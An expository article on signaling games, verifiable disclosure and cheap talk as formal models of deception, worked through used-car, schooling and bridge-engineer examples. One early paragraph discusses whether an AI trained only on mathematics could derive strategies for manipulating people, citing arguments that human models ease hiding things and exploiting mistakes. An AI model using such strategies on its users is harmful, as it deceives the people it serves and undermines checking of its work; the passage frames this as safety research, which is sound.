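# Signaling games, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion as formal theories of deception

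## Senders, receivers and beliefs: the terms of the models

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between two players, one of whom knows something the other does not. The informed player, called the sender, chooses a message. The other player, the receiver, sees the message and then takes an action that affects them both. According to Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), the earliest such models were about workers who acquire an education to show employers their ability and animals that display their fitness to mates. Economists, biologists and political scientists have since used the same kind of game to study deer antlers, advertising, bargaining and lobbying.

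Senders in these games often gain when the receiver believes something false or overlooks something true, so the games are a natural place to look for a theory of deception. It is less clear which of them describe deception, and under what definition. A separate question is whether an AI system that had learned only mathematics, including these games as theorems, could derive strategies from them that work on people. It might be unable to derive the strategies, the strategies might be useless without some knowledge of people, or the system might derive them but never use them.

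The case for building such a system is that it would be worse at manipulating its users and its work would be easier to check. The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to hide things from them and exploit their mistakes. Checking would be easier because, if the system never learned what human judges like, a design that looks good to them is more likely to be good.

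### The game

Suppose the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or bad, and a potential buyer does not. The car's quality is the *state*. (When the unknown fact is about the sender, such as a worker's ability, economists usually call it the sender's *type*. The mathematics is the same.) Before anyone speaks, the buyer knows that 40 percent of cars like this one are good, so she gives this car a 0.4 probability of being good. That probability is her *prior*. In the standard game the prior is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other does, and so on.

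The seller then sends a *message*, here "good" or "bad". A message can be anything the sender can choose and the receiver can see, such as a warranty or a university degree. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used "signal" only for attributes a job applicant can alter, such as schooling, and called those the applicant can't alter, such as age, "indices".

The buyer hears the message and takes an *action*, which here is the price she offers. A good car is worth $7,000 to her and a bad one nothing. Rival buyers will outbid her if she offers less than the car is worth on average, so she offers $7,000 times the probability that the car is good. Without a message, she would offer $2,800. The seller wants to be rid of the car and accepts whatever price he can get.

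A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player likes the outcome. In Sobel's general form, it may depend on the state, the message and the action. The seller's payoff is the price he gets minus any cost of the message, and the buyer's is the value of the car minus the price.

The model describes the buyer only by her prior, her payoff and her rule for revising her beliefs, leaving out traits such as pride and mood. These three elements are enough to work out what she will do, though real buyers may not resemble her.

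### Bayes' rule

Suppose sellers of good cars always say "good", and sellers of bad cars say it half the time. How much should the buyer trust the word?

Take 100 cars. Forty are good, and their sellers all say "good". Sixty are bad; thirty of their sellers say "good" and thirty admit the truth. A buyer who hears "good" is therefore facing one of 70 sellers, 40 of whom have a good car. A buyer who hears "bad" is facing one of 30 sellers, none of whom has a good car. Bayes' rule is this piece of counting written with probabilities:

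$$\Pr(\text{good car} \mid \text{"good"}) = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.3} \approx 0.57$$

The numerator of Bayes' rule is the prior probability of a good car times the probability that its seller says "good". The denominator is the sum of the same product over every state in which the buyer might hear "good". The buyer's *posteriors*, her updated probabilities that the car is good, are 0.57 after "good" and 0 after "bad", so she offers $4,000 in the first case and nothing in the second.

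The message's effect is easier to see in odds. Before the message, the odds that the car was good were 2 to 3. Sellers of good cars say "good" twice as often as sellers of bad ones, so hearing the word doubles the odds to 4 to 3. If both kinds of seller said it equally often, hearing it would leave the odds unchanged.

The buyer hears "good" 70 percent of the time and "bad" 30 percent of the time, so her average posterior is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.4, which is the same as her prior. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that this holds in any equilibrium and explains that a receiver who expected the message to raise her belief on average should have raised it already. A seller can raise such a buyer's belief on some occasions only by lowering it on others.

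If every seller told the truth, the 40 good cars would sell for $7,000 each and the 60 bad ones for nothing, for a total of $280,000. When half of the bad-car sellers lie, the 70 cars described as good sell for $4,000 each, and the total is again $280,000. Buyers as a group lose nothing, because they expect some sellers to lie and pay less accordingly. Sellers of good cars each get $3,000 less than their cars are worth, and that money goes to the liars.

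Thirty buyers have each paid $4,000 for a worthless car, though each reasoned correctly from what she knew. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses this pattern of messages as an example and concludes that the seller has deceived them, under a definition that compares the buyer's belief with the more accurate one she would have formed had the seller said "bad".

### Equilibrium

So far we have assumed the seller's habits and the buyer's knowledge of them. An *equilibrium* supplies both. A strategy is a complete plan. The seller's plan specifies what to say about each kind of car, and the buyer's specifies what to offer after each message. In an equilibrium, the seller's plan is the best he can do against the buyer's plan, the buyer's plan is the best she can do given her beliefs, and her beliefs follow from the seller's plan by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If the seller's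 plan is never to say "bad", the rule doesn't apply after that message because the formula would divide by zero, so this definition lets the buyer believe anything about a seller who says it.

Spence describes equilibrium as something that experience could produce, so the players need not solve for it. An employer hires people based on their schooling, later learns how productive they are, adjusts her beliefs and the wages she offers, and hires again. The next applicants respond to the new wages. The market is in equilibrium when her beliefs lead to data that confirm them. Likewise, buyers who believe that a car described as "good" has a 57 percent chance of being good, and who later find that 57 percent of the cars they bought on that description run well, have no reason to change their belief.

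The half-honest seller is not in equilibrium if words cost nothing. The seller of a bad car gets $4,000 by saying "good" and nothing by saying "bad", so he has no reason to say "bad". All sellers of bad cars therefore say "good", and the price buyers pay after hearing "good" falls to $2,800.

A fine can hold him in place. Let a court fine anyone who said "good" of a bad car, and let the money go to the state. (This is a small variant of a model that Little sets out, in which a message costs one type more than the other.) A person will toss a coin between two options only if both pay the same, so the seller of a bad car will lie half the time only if lying and admitting the truth leave him equally well off. That happens when the fine is exactly $4,000. Other fines produce other behavior, as the same arithmetic shows:

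| Fine for a false "good" | Sellers of bad cars say "good" | Offer after "good" |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 or more | never | $7,000 |
| $4,000 | half the time | $4,000 |
| $2,800 or less | always | $2,800 |

If the fine is $7,000 or more, the equilibrium is *separating*, meaning that each type sends its own message and the buyer learns the state. If the fine is $2,800 or less, the equilibrium is *pooling*, meaning that both types send the same message and the buyer keeps her prior belief. Nobody says "bad" in the pooling equilibrium because the buyer would still offer nothing to a seller who did. If the fine is between those amounts, the messages partly reveal the state in equilibrium, and the price after "good" equals the fine.

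The table omits some equilibria. Whatever the fine, there is another pooling equilibrium in which every seller says "bad". Buyers expect this, offer $2,800 to anyone who says "bad", and would offer no more to anyone who said "good". Although this looks perverse, no one can gain by changing only their own behavior. Little makes the same point about his own model, in which a message may be able to distinguish the better type, but the receiver need not interpret it that way. Games of this kind usually have many equilibria, and much of the theory consists of arguments for discarding some of them.

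In a *babbling* equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver does not respond to them. If there were no fine, for example, every seller might toss a coin to decide whether to say "good" or "bad", whatever his car is like. The buyer would rightly ignore the message and offer $2,800 either way, so the seller would lose nothing by tossing the coin. In a pooling equilibrium, by contrast, all the sellers send the same message, and a different message might still change the buyer's mind if somebody sent it.

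When messages don't directly affect payoffs, a babbling equilibrium always exists, as Sobel points out in *Signaling Games*, even if the two players want exactly the same thing. A woman selling her car to her sister could end up in one even if she wants her sister to pay no more than the car is worth. If the sister ignores what she says, the seller has no reason to choose her words with care, and if the seller chooses them at random, the sister is right to ignore them. The definition of equilibrium therefore cannot by itself explain why communication ever succeeds.

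### Four rules of communication

Little calls it the central puzzle of persuasion that anyone listens to a sender who she knows is trying to change her beliefs. The used-car market without a fine is a plain case of it. Most of the theory consists of changing what the sender can say, what it costs him to say it, or when he has to decide, and the main models follow four rules:

- Messages may cost something, and cost some types more than others, as education costs the less productive workers more in Spence's job market.
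- Messages may be open to proof, so that the sender can hold facts back but cannot state false ones: Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, has a salesman who may report or conceal each piece of data about his product but may not misreport any.
- Messages may be free and impossible to check, which economists call cheap talk and which Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied in the case of a better-informed sender whose listener makes a decision that affects them both.
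- Messages may come from a rule that the sender fixes before he learns the state and cannot tamper with afterwards, which is the assumption of Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the work on persuasion, treats Bayesian persuasion as another communication protocol alongside the other three kinds of model, but one in which the sender has more power to commit. *Commitment* here means the ability to settle in advance how messages will depend on the state. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) goes further and treats cheap talk, provable messages and Bayesian persuasion as special cases of a single game. The cases differ in whether the receiver can verify the messages and how far the sender can commit.

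Some terms change meaning between these literatures. For Spence, a signal is something an individual applicant has, such as twelve years of schooling. For Kamenica and Gentzkow, a signal is the whole rule that gives the probability of each message in each state, and a particular message is a "realization" of it. "Persuasion" also varies, since Milgrom's "persuasion game" involves provable messages and no commitment to such a rule.

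Commitment also makes it possible to sustain the half-honest seller without a fine. Suppose the owner of a large car lot sets up a machine that inspects each car and prints "good" for every good one and for a randomly chosen half of the bad ones. He posts these instructions where buyers can read them before any inspection, and he can neither alter nor hide a printout. As before, 40 of the 70 cars with "good" printouts are good, so the buyer offers $4,000. This no longer requires a fine of exactly the right size, because by the time anyone knows what a particular car is like, the owner has no decision left to make about it.

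## The view that costs and proof bring out the truth: Spence, Grossman and Milgrom

When a seller says nothing about his car, a buyer can ask what kind of seller would choose to stay silent. She can ask the same about a seller who offers a warranty, and an employer can ask it about an applicant who has spent four years at university. From the early 1970s economists developed this reasoning into theorems, which together make the best case that an informed person cannot hide what he knows for long from an audience that reasons. The theorems apply when messages take money or effort to send, or when the sender can prove what he says. They don't cover cases where the audience doesn't know whether he has anything to hide.

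### Schooling as a signal

Spence works through an example with two groups of job applicants. Members of Group I produce 1 unit of output and members of Group II produce 2. An employer can't see how much an applicant will produce when she hires them, but she can see their schooling, and she pays each applicant what she expects that applicant to produce. Schooling adds nothing to what anyone produces. The cost of an amount y of schooling, in money and effort together, is y for a member of Group I and only y/2 for a member of Group II.

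Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least r units of schooling produces 2 and that anyone with less produces 1. Schooling beyond r earns nothing extra, and neither does schooling that falls short of it, so every applicant chooses either r or none. The employer's belief turns out to be correct if Group I chooses none and Group II chooses r, which requires

$$2 - r < 1 \ \text{ (for Group I)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - \frac{r}{2} > 1 \ \text{ (for Group II)}.$$

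Group I does not enroll when the schooling requirement r is above 1, and Group II enrolls when r is below 2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If r is 1.5, a member of Group I would keep 0.5 after paying for her schooling, less than the 1 she gets without it. A member of Group II would keep 1.25, more than the 1 she would otherwise get.

The requirement works because the extra wage of 1 is less than the schooling would cost Group I and more than it costs Group II. If schooling cost both groups the same, no requirement could separate them, since meeting it would be worthwhile for both or for neither. Spence concludes that an attribute can keep conveying information only if it costs the more productive people less. In Sobel's general version, which economists call the *single-crossing condition*, whenever a lower type is willing to send a costlier signal in return for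 a better response, every higher type strictly prefers to send it.

A difference in cost does not always separate the groups. If schooling came only in blocks of 1 or 3 units, 3 units would cost Group II 1.5, more than the extra wage. One unit would cost Group I exactly the extra wage, so its members would lose nothing by copying Group II.

### Why the able group pays

The employer judges everyone correctly, and schooling has made nobody more productive. Group II still pays for it because a member who skipped it would look just like a member of Group I and earn 1.

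If the groups are equal in size, an employer who knew nothing about individual applicants would pay everyone 1.5. When the requirement is 1.5, Group I gets 1 and Group II keeps 1.25, so both groups would be better off if nobody could signal. In Spence's example, Group II can gain from signaling only if it is a minority. If four in five applicants were in Group I, the wage without signaling would be 1.2, while a requirement of 1.1 would leave a member of Group II with 1.45.

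The separating equilibrium in the used-car market with a $7,000 fine for false claims cost nothing, because nobody lied and so nobody paid the fine. With schooling, the people whose signal is true bear the cost. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each member of Group II another 0.4, and the employer learns nothing more.

### Types that stay hidden

The same job market also has pooling equilibria. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the requirement is 1.2, but the employer now regards anyone below it as an average applicant and pays 1.5. A member of Group II who met the requirement would earn 2 and keep 1.4, so she doesn't enroll, and a member of Group I has even less reason to. The employer hires only people without schooling, and half of them produce 2, as she expected. She never meets anyone with 1.2 units of schooling, so she can't test her belief about such people.

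In another equilibrium, everyone goes to school and the employer still learns nothing. Suppose she assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is in Group I and anyone with 0.4 or more is an average applicant. Getting 0.4 units raises the wage from 1 to 1.5 and costs at most 0.4, so everyone does it. Spence points out that such a job prerequisite can persist indefinitely even though it conveys no information.

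Game theorists have proposed rules for how a receiver should interpret a signal that nobody was expected to send, and one of these rules gives a reason to expect separation instead. Under this rule, which Sobel describes as the *intuitive criterion*, the receiver rules out any type that could not gain by sending the signal. Suppose an applicant has 0.8 units of schooling in the pooling equilibrium where nobody is expected to have any. A member of Group I could keep at most 1.2 this way, less than the 1.5 she gets without schooling, while a member of Group II could keep 1.6, which is more. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is in Group II and pay her 2. Once employers do this, the pooling equilibrium no longer holds.

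The same reasoning rules out a requirement that is higher than necessary. If employers ask for 1.5 and someone arrives with 1.1, she must be in Group II, because a member of Group I would be worse off getting that much education even if she earned the top wage. Only 1, the lowest requirement that separates the groups, remains.

Sobel points out that this result depends, unreasonably, on which types exist and not on how common they are. If one applicant in a million were in Group I, every member of Group II would still spend 0.5 to avoid being mistaken for that person, although the average wage would be almost 2. If Group I were empty, they would spend nothing. Sobel considers pooling more plausible when the low type is this rare. So costs can bring out the truth, but the argument that they must do so relies on a rule that gives strange results in some cases.

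### The price of silence

A seller who can prove his claims doesn't need to spend money to stand out. Suppose that a car's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a car of quality 0.3 is worth 0.3 to a buyer. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost, with an inspection report he can't forge, or keep quiet. Rival buyers again push the price up to the expected quality.

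A buyer who ignored the seller's motives would value a silent seller's car at the average, 0.5. At that price, every seller whose car is worth more than 0.5 gains by showing his report. The silent sellers are then those with cars worth between 0 and 0.5, and a buyer who realizes this will pay the average of those, 0.25. Sellers with cars worth between 0.25 and 0.5 now show their reports too. That leaves cars worth between 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The price of a silent seller's car halves at every step, and after ten steps it is below 0.001.

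These steps describe a line of reasoning, and laboratory experiments can test how far people follow it. The equilibrium can be derived more directly. Let p be the price that buyers pay a silent seller. Sellers whose cars are worth more than p show their reports and the rest keep quiet, so the silent sellers' cars are worth p/2 on average. In equilibrium the price must equal that average, so p = p/2, which means that p is 0 and every seller whose car is worth anything proves its quality.

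Economists call this result *unraveling*. Grossman and Milgrom both proved versions in which the seller can also make vague statements, as long as they are true. Grossman's version appeared in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

In Grossman's example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, she should expect an empty box. In general, she assumes the worst that is consistent with what the seller has told her, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The seller can then do no better than tell her everything.

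Milgrom's proof is different and doesn't need all qualities to be equally likely. In outline, a seller who can prove the quality of his product never has to accept less than it is worth. Buyers who reason correctly pay what the products are worth on average, for the same reason that a message cannot raise their beliefs on average. Since no seller gets less than his product is worth, and sellers on average get no more, each seller gets exactly what his product is worth.

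Grossman considered a monopolist selling a new product to customers who deal with him only once. Such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Unlike Spence's employer, who learns from experience what schooling indicates, Grossman's buyer can infer what silence indicates from what the seller wants. Where the argument holds, if lying is already illegal, also requiring sellers to disclose what they know would change nothing.

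### When only the breakdown is visible

Grossman extends the argument to sellers who can't prove quality but can offer a guarantee. A machine might be worth $100 to its buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks down. The seller knows how likely it is to work. He can charge $100 and promise to pay the buyer $100 if it breaks down. She then doesn't need to know anything about its quality.

Suppose he offers the machine for $80 with no warranty. If it had a 90 percent chance of working, he would not make this offer, because selling it with a full warranty would earn him $90 on average. He gains from the offer only if the machine's chance of working is below 80 percent, in which case the machine is worth less than $80 to her. The same reasoning applies at any price, so she should refuse any no-warranty offer that would leave him better off than selling with a full warranty.

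The argument requires that both sides can see whether the machine has broken down and that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown. If the buyer could affect it, they might stop looking after a fully insured machine.

### What unraveling needs

The price of silence falls all the way to zero only under several assumptions:

- The seller can prove good news and can't fake it. A doctor may really be the best in the world at treating ulcers, but, as Grossman notes, patients have no easy way to check such a claim, and explaining the evidence might take four years of medical training. Proof in one direction is enough, though. A pianist can show that she plays at least this well, and unraveling does not require her to show that she can play no better.
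- Proof is free. If a report costs 0.1, a seller with a car of quality t is indifferent when t − 0.1 equals t/2, so cars below 0.2 stay hidden. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this exception to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. The form of the cost matters. If the report costs a tenth of the car's value, the equation becomes 0.9t = t/2, and everyone discloses again. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find more generally that full disclosure can survive positive costs, especially if the costs vary or extreme qualities are fairly common.
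- In any silent group, somebody would rather stand out. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that this fails in many settings. If an underqualified applicant and an overqualified one both want to look average, neither gains by speaking up.
- The buyer's response changes with every change in her beliefs. Suppose that the price is fixed at 0.4 and she can only take it or leave it. If all sellers keep quiet, she expects a car worth 0.5 and buys it, so the seller of a car worth 0.1 makes a sale and the seller of a car worth 0.9 has no reason to say so. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyzes receivers who have only a few possible actions, and finds that senders can use this to withhold information.
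- The buyer can take in all the evidence. In a variant of Milgrom's model the salesman has many facts to report and the buyer can absorb only a few. He picks the most favorable ones, and she assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those he reported.
- The buyer knows that the seller is informed. Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples.

### Hiding among people who don't know

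Managers often withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without changing its earnings. If unraveling held, they would publish these forecasts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, proposed two explanations, one of which is that investors can't tell whether a manager is withholding a forecast or doesn't have one. Milgrom had suggested a similar case in 1981, in which a buyer can't verify what facts a salesman has, but he did not pursue it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

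Suppose half of all used-car sellers have had their car inspected, while the other half know no more about their car than the buyer does. A seller with a report can show it or hide it. A seller without one can't prove that he doesn't have one.

Let t be the price that a silent seller gets. Informed sellers with cars better than t show their reports, and those with worse cars hide them. Of all sellers, then, half are uninformed, with cars worth 0.5 on average. Another fraction, t/2, are informed and hiding, with cars worth t/2 on average. The price must equal the average over everyone who is silent:

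$$t = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{t}{2} \times \tfrac{t}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{t}{2}}$$

Multiplying out gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A seller who knows his car is worth 0.1 keeps quiet and sells it for 0.414, as does every other informed seller whose car is worth less than that. The price stops falling because the uninformed sellers stay in the silent group however low the price goes, and their cars keep the average from falling further.

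The buyer cannot protect herself by being more suspicious, because in equilibrium she already values a silent seller's car as low as any cutoff for hiding would justify. If no informed sellers hid, a silent seller's car would be worth 0.5 on average. As the cutoff rises, this average falls while sellers with the worst cars join the silent group, then rises once the sellers joining have cars better than the group's average. It is back at 0.5 if everybody keeps quiet. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) describes this curve as U-shaped, with its lowest point at Jung and Kwon's equilibrium. In the car example, the lowest point is 0.414.

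She can be more suspicious if the seller is more likely to be informed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that silence is then more likely to come from concealment. If the seller is informed with probability q, the algebra above gives a price of √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)), which produces these values:

| Chance that the seller is informed | Price after silence | Share of silent sellers who are hiding a report |
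|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% |

Because all values of quality are equally likely, the price is also the fraction of informed sellers who hide what they know. Even when 99 percent of sellers are informed, 9 percent of the informed sellers can still pass as uninformed.

As with the half-honest sellers, the buyers lose nothing on average. The uninformed sellers bear the cost. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, state Jung and Kwon's equation in a form that makes this visible:

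$$(1-q)(m-t) = q\int_0^t F(x)\,dx$$

Here m is the average quality and F(x) is the probability that quality is below x. The left side is what uninformed sellers lose because buyers suspect them of hiding low quality, and the right side is what the hiding sellers gain. In the 50 percent case, both kinds of seller get 0.414 for a car, but the average car is worth 0.5 if its seller is uninformed and 0.207 if its seller is hiding. Averaged over all sellers, the loss and the gain are both 0.043.

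This is the basic formal account of hiding by silence because it needs few assumptions. The seller says nothing false and could disclose at no cost, and the buyer reasons without error. She knows that 29 percent of silent sellers are hiding something, but not which ones. Whether they deceive her depends on the definition of deception. A seller can hide as long as some others have nothing to report and can't prove it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies these conditions as the common theme of a family of models in which unraveling fails. In these models, the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't prove that he lacks any.

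Delay doesn't always hurt a person who withholds information. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, extend Dye's model to a manager who may learn two facts over two periods. If he ends up disclosing only one, investors in the model value the company at least as highly when he discloses it late as when he discloses it early, even though a manager who discloses early seems less likely to be holding something back.

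The reason is what investors infer about the fact the manager hasn't disclosed. A manager who was silent in the first period may have known this fact already, and he would have published it then if it had been moderately good. Investors can therefore rule out some moderately good values. These values are below the average that investors assign to the undisclosed fact, so ruling them out raises that average.

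Jung and Kwon consider how news from another source can lead a seller to disclose a report he had been hiding. Suppose that half of sellers are informed, and that one of them is hiding a report that his car is worth 0.3. Buyers then learn from another source that the car can't be worth more than 0.5. This halves the range of possible quality, so the price they will pay without a report also falls by half, to 0.207, and the seller now gets more by showing his report. Buyers learn that the car is worth more than they expected after the news, but also that he had been withholding the report.

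## The view that biased advisers become vague: Crawford and Sobel on cheap talk

A city council has to decide how much to spend on repairing a bridge, and only the city's engineer knows how much the repair requires. He can't prove his estimate to people without his training, and he can report a high figure as easily as a low one. He also likes to build solidly, so he would always spend somewhat more than the council would. Crawford and Sobel concluded that if the council knows how far his wishes differ from its own, it learns from his reports only roughly what the bridge needs, and exaggerating wins him no extra money on average.

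### Partly shared interests

In the used-car market without fines, buyers learned nothing from sellers' claims, because every seller wanted the highest price, whatever his car was like. Sobel (2007) states in *Cheap Talk* that, in general, free messages can carry information only if senders who know different things want the receiver to do different things. The two players also need some interests in common. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that if one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both the same payoff as babbling.

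The engineer meets both conditions. He and the council want a small budget for a bridge that needs little work and a large one for a bridge that needs a lot, and they disagree only about the exact amount.

Let t be the cost of the necessary repair in millions of dollars, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The council hears the engineer's report and spends a. Each side wants its loss to be as small as possible:

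$$\text{council's loss} = (a - t)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{engineer's loss} = (a - t - b)^2$$

The number b is the engineer's *bias*, the difference between the budget he wants and the one that is best for the council. The council knows b. In most of what follows b is 0.12, so the engineer wants $120,000 more than the repair requires. Because the losses are squared, missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1, and the council does best to spend the average cost of the repairs that are consistent with what it has heard.

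### Why the exact truth can't get through

Suppose the council believes every figure it hears and spends that amount. If a bridge needs $400,000, the engineer wants $520,000, so he reports $520,000. A council that expected this could subtract $120,000 from every report, but he would then report $640,000 and still get the budget he wants. He can add back any fixed discount, at least until he runs out of plausible figures. However small b is, the engineer would gain by adding b to figures the council trusted, so the council can't learn the exact cost of every repair in any equilibrium.

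This argument works only if the engineer can exaggerate slightly. If repairs came only in steps of $250,000, the smallest possible exaggeration would give him $130,000 more than he wanted, while telling the truth would leave him $120,000 short, so he would tell the truth. With steps of $100,000, he would exaggerate. Wolitzky analyzes a similar case with a larger bias and notes that making the steps finer eventually eliminates the honest equilibrium, whatever the bias.

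### Ranges in place of figures

Now suppose the engineer says only which of several ranges the cost falls in, and the council spends the midpoint of that range. He will report the right range if he never prefers the budget he would get by reporting another.

The engineers to check are those whose repair costs lie exactly on the boundary between two ranges. Such an engineer must be indifferent between the two budgets. If he preferred the higher one, so would engineers with slightly cheaper repairs, and they would report the wrong range. He is indifferent when the budget he wants lies halfway between the two on offer. For a boundary at tᵢ, with neighboring boundaries tᵢ₋₁ below it and tᵢ₊₁ above it, this means

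$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1} + t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i + t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. The engineer at the boundary wants b more than his repair costs. For him to be indifferent, the higher budget must therefore be further from that cost than the lower budget is, by 2b. Each budget lies half a range away from the boundary, so the ranges themselves differ by twice as much.

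This limits how many ranges can fit between 0 and 1. If the lowest has length L and there are N of them, their lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

$$NL + 2N(N-1)b = 1$$

Since L has to be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The greatest number of ranges is the largest whole number N that satisfies this condition, which is

$$N^* = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}} \, \right\rceil$$

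where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

### The engineer with a bias of 0.12

When b is 0.12, two ranges fit because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.12 is 0.48, which is less than 1, but three do not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.12 is 1.44. The lower range has length (1 − 0.48)/2, or 0.26, and the upper range is 0.48 longer, at 0.74. So the engineer reports either that the cost is between 0 and 0.26 or that it is between 0.26 and 1, and the council spends 0.13 or 0.63 accordingly.

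An engineer whose repair costs 0.26 wants to spend 0.38. The two possible budgets, 0.13 and 0.63, are each 0.25 away from that amount, so he is indifferent between them, as required. If the repair costs 0.20, he wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so he reports the lower range. If it costs 0.30, he wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so he reports the higher range.

For a range of length ℓ, the council's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the cost falls in that range with probability ℓ. Its expected loss is therefore

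$$\frac{0.26^3 + 0.74^3}{12} \approx 0.035$$

With no information, the council would spend 0.5 on every bridge, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The engineer's report cuts that loss by more than half, even though he can say only one of two things.

The engineer's bias gains him nothing on average. The council spends $130,000 on 26 percent of bridges and $630,000 on the other 74 percent, which averages $500,000, the same as the average repair cost. An engineer whose repair costs $300,000 gets more than twice that, but one whose repair costs $950,000 says the same thing and gets the same $630,000, because he can't distinguish himself from engineers who would like $950,000 for cheaper repairs.

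The engineer suffers from this too. His expected loss is the council's plus b², or about 0.050. If he had to report exact costs, he would always get $120,000 less than he wants, but his loss would be only 0.014. He would therefore gladly give up the ability to exaggerate before seeing the bridge, though once he had seen it, he would exaggerate if the council trusted his figures.

### More bias, fewer ranges

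| Bias b | Greatest number of ranges | Length of the longest range | Council's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

When the bias reaches $250,000, the council learns nothing, although both sides still want to spend more on worse bridges. Even with a bias of $10,000, the engineer's reports group about the most expensive quarter of repairs into a single range. The reports are always vaguest about the most expensive repairs because the engineer favors high budgets, which makes a claim that costs are high less believable than an admission that they are low.

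Crawford and Sobel proved, rather than assumed, that the engineer speaks in ranges in every equilibrium, and their proof covers a wider class of losses. The main step is to show that the council can't use budgets that are close together. For any two budgets it sometimes chooses, there is a repair cost at which the engineer is indifferent between them. The lower budget goes only to bridges that cost less than this to repair, so it can't exceed this cost. The budget the engineer wants is b above the cost and halfway between the two budgets, so they must be at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of budgets can therefore fit between 0 and 1. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that equilibria with these ranges exist, and the theorem still holds.

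### Comparisons and second opinions

The engineer has one fact to report and nobody to contradict him, but biased advisers can convey more in other settings. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The value to her of each good, and of keeping her money, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller knows what both goods are worth to her and wants only to make a sale. She would have no reason to believe him if he praised either good on its own, but he can truthfully tell her which is better because he doesn't mind which one she buys. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. His indifference makes this an exception to the rule that different senders must want different actions.

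A council could also ask two engineers who both know the cost. Suppose that if their reports agree, it spends the reported amount, and if they don't, it chooses a budget that both would hate. Neither can then gain by being the only one to exaggerate, so both can report the exact figure in equilibrium. Wolitzky says that it may not be realistic to assume a single punishment that works in every state. If the engineers' biases differ, the council would have to vary the punishment, which works if the biases are small compared with the range of possible budgets.

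### The same outcome told in lies

Sobel observes in *Lying and Deception in Games* that the sender in the 1982 model never has to say anything false, because any equilibrium has a version in which he truthfully names the range. But he can't always tell the whole truth, which would mean giving exact figures.

The same outcome can arise when the engineers always lie. Suppose they say "at most $260,000" when the repair costs more than that, and "more than $260,000" when it costs less. The council knows this, so it spends $630,000 when it hears "at most $260,000". Every report is false in its accepted meaning, yet every bridge gets the same budget as before and the council is just as well informed. Sobel proves that swapping messages in this way always turns one cheap-talk equilibrium into another, provided the receiver's interpretation changes to match.

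The number of false statements in an equilibrium therefore doesn't show how badly the listener is misled. In a milder and perhaps more familiar version, senders only inflate their claims. Engineers with cheap repairs might say "$800,000" and everyone else "a million", and the council would read "$800,000" as "at most $260,000". Kartik and Sobel (2010), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, restrict senders to strategies in which a higher state never leads to a lower message. After also discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative, they predict this kind of inflation, with senders using only relatively high messages.

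### Which equilibrium to expect

With a bias of 0.12, the council and the engineer might settle on the two ranges or on babbling, in which the council spends $500,000 whatever the engineer says. In general, an equilibrium exists for every number of ranges from one, which is babbling, up to the largest number that fits. Crawford and Sobel favored the equilibrium with the most ranges because, under an extra condition that the bridge example satisfies, both players prefer it before the sender learns the state.

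An engineer who has already seen the bridge may prefer babbling. If the repair costs $380,000, he wants to spend exactly $500,000, which is what he gets with babbling. With two ranges he would get $630,000.

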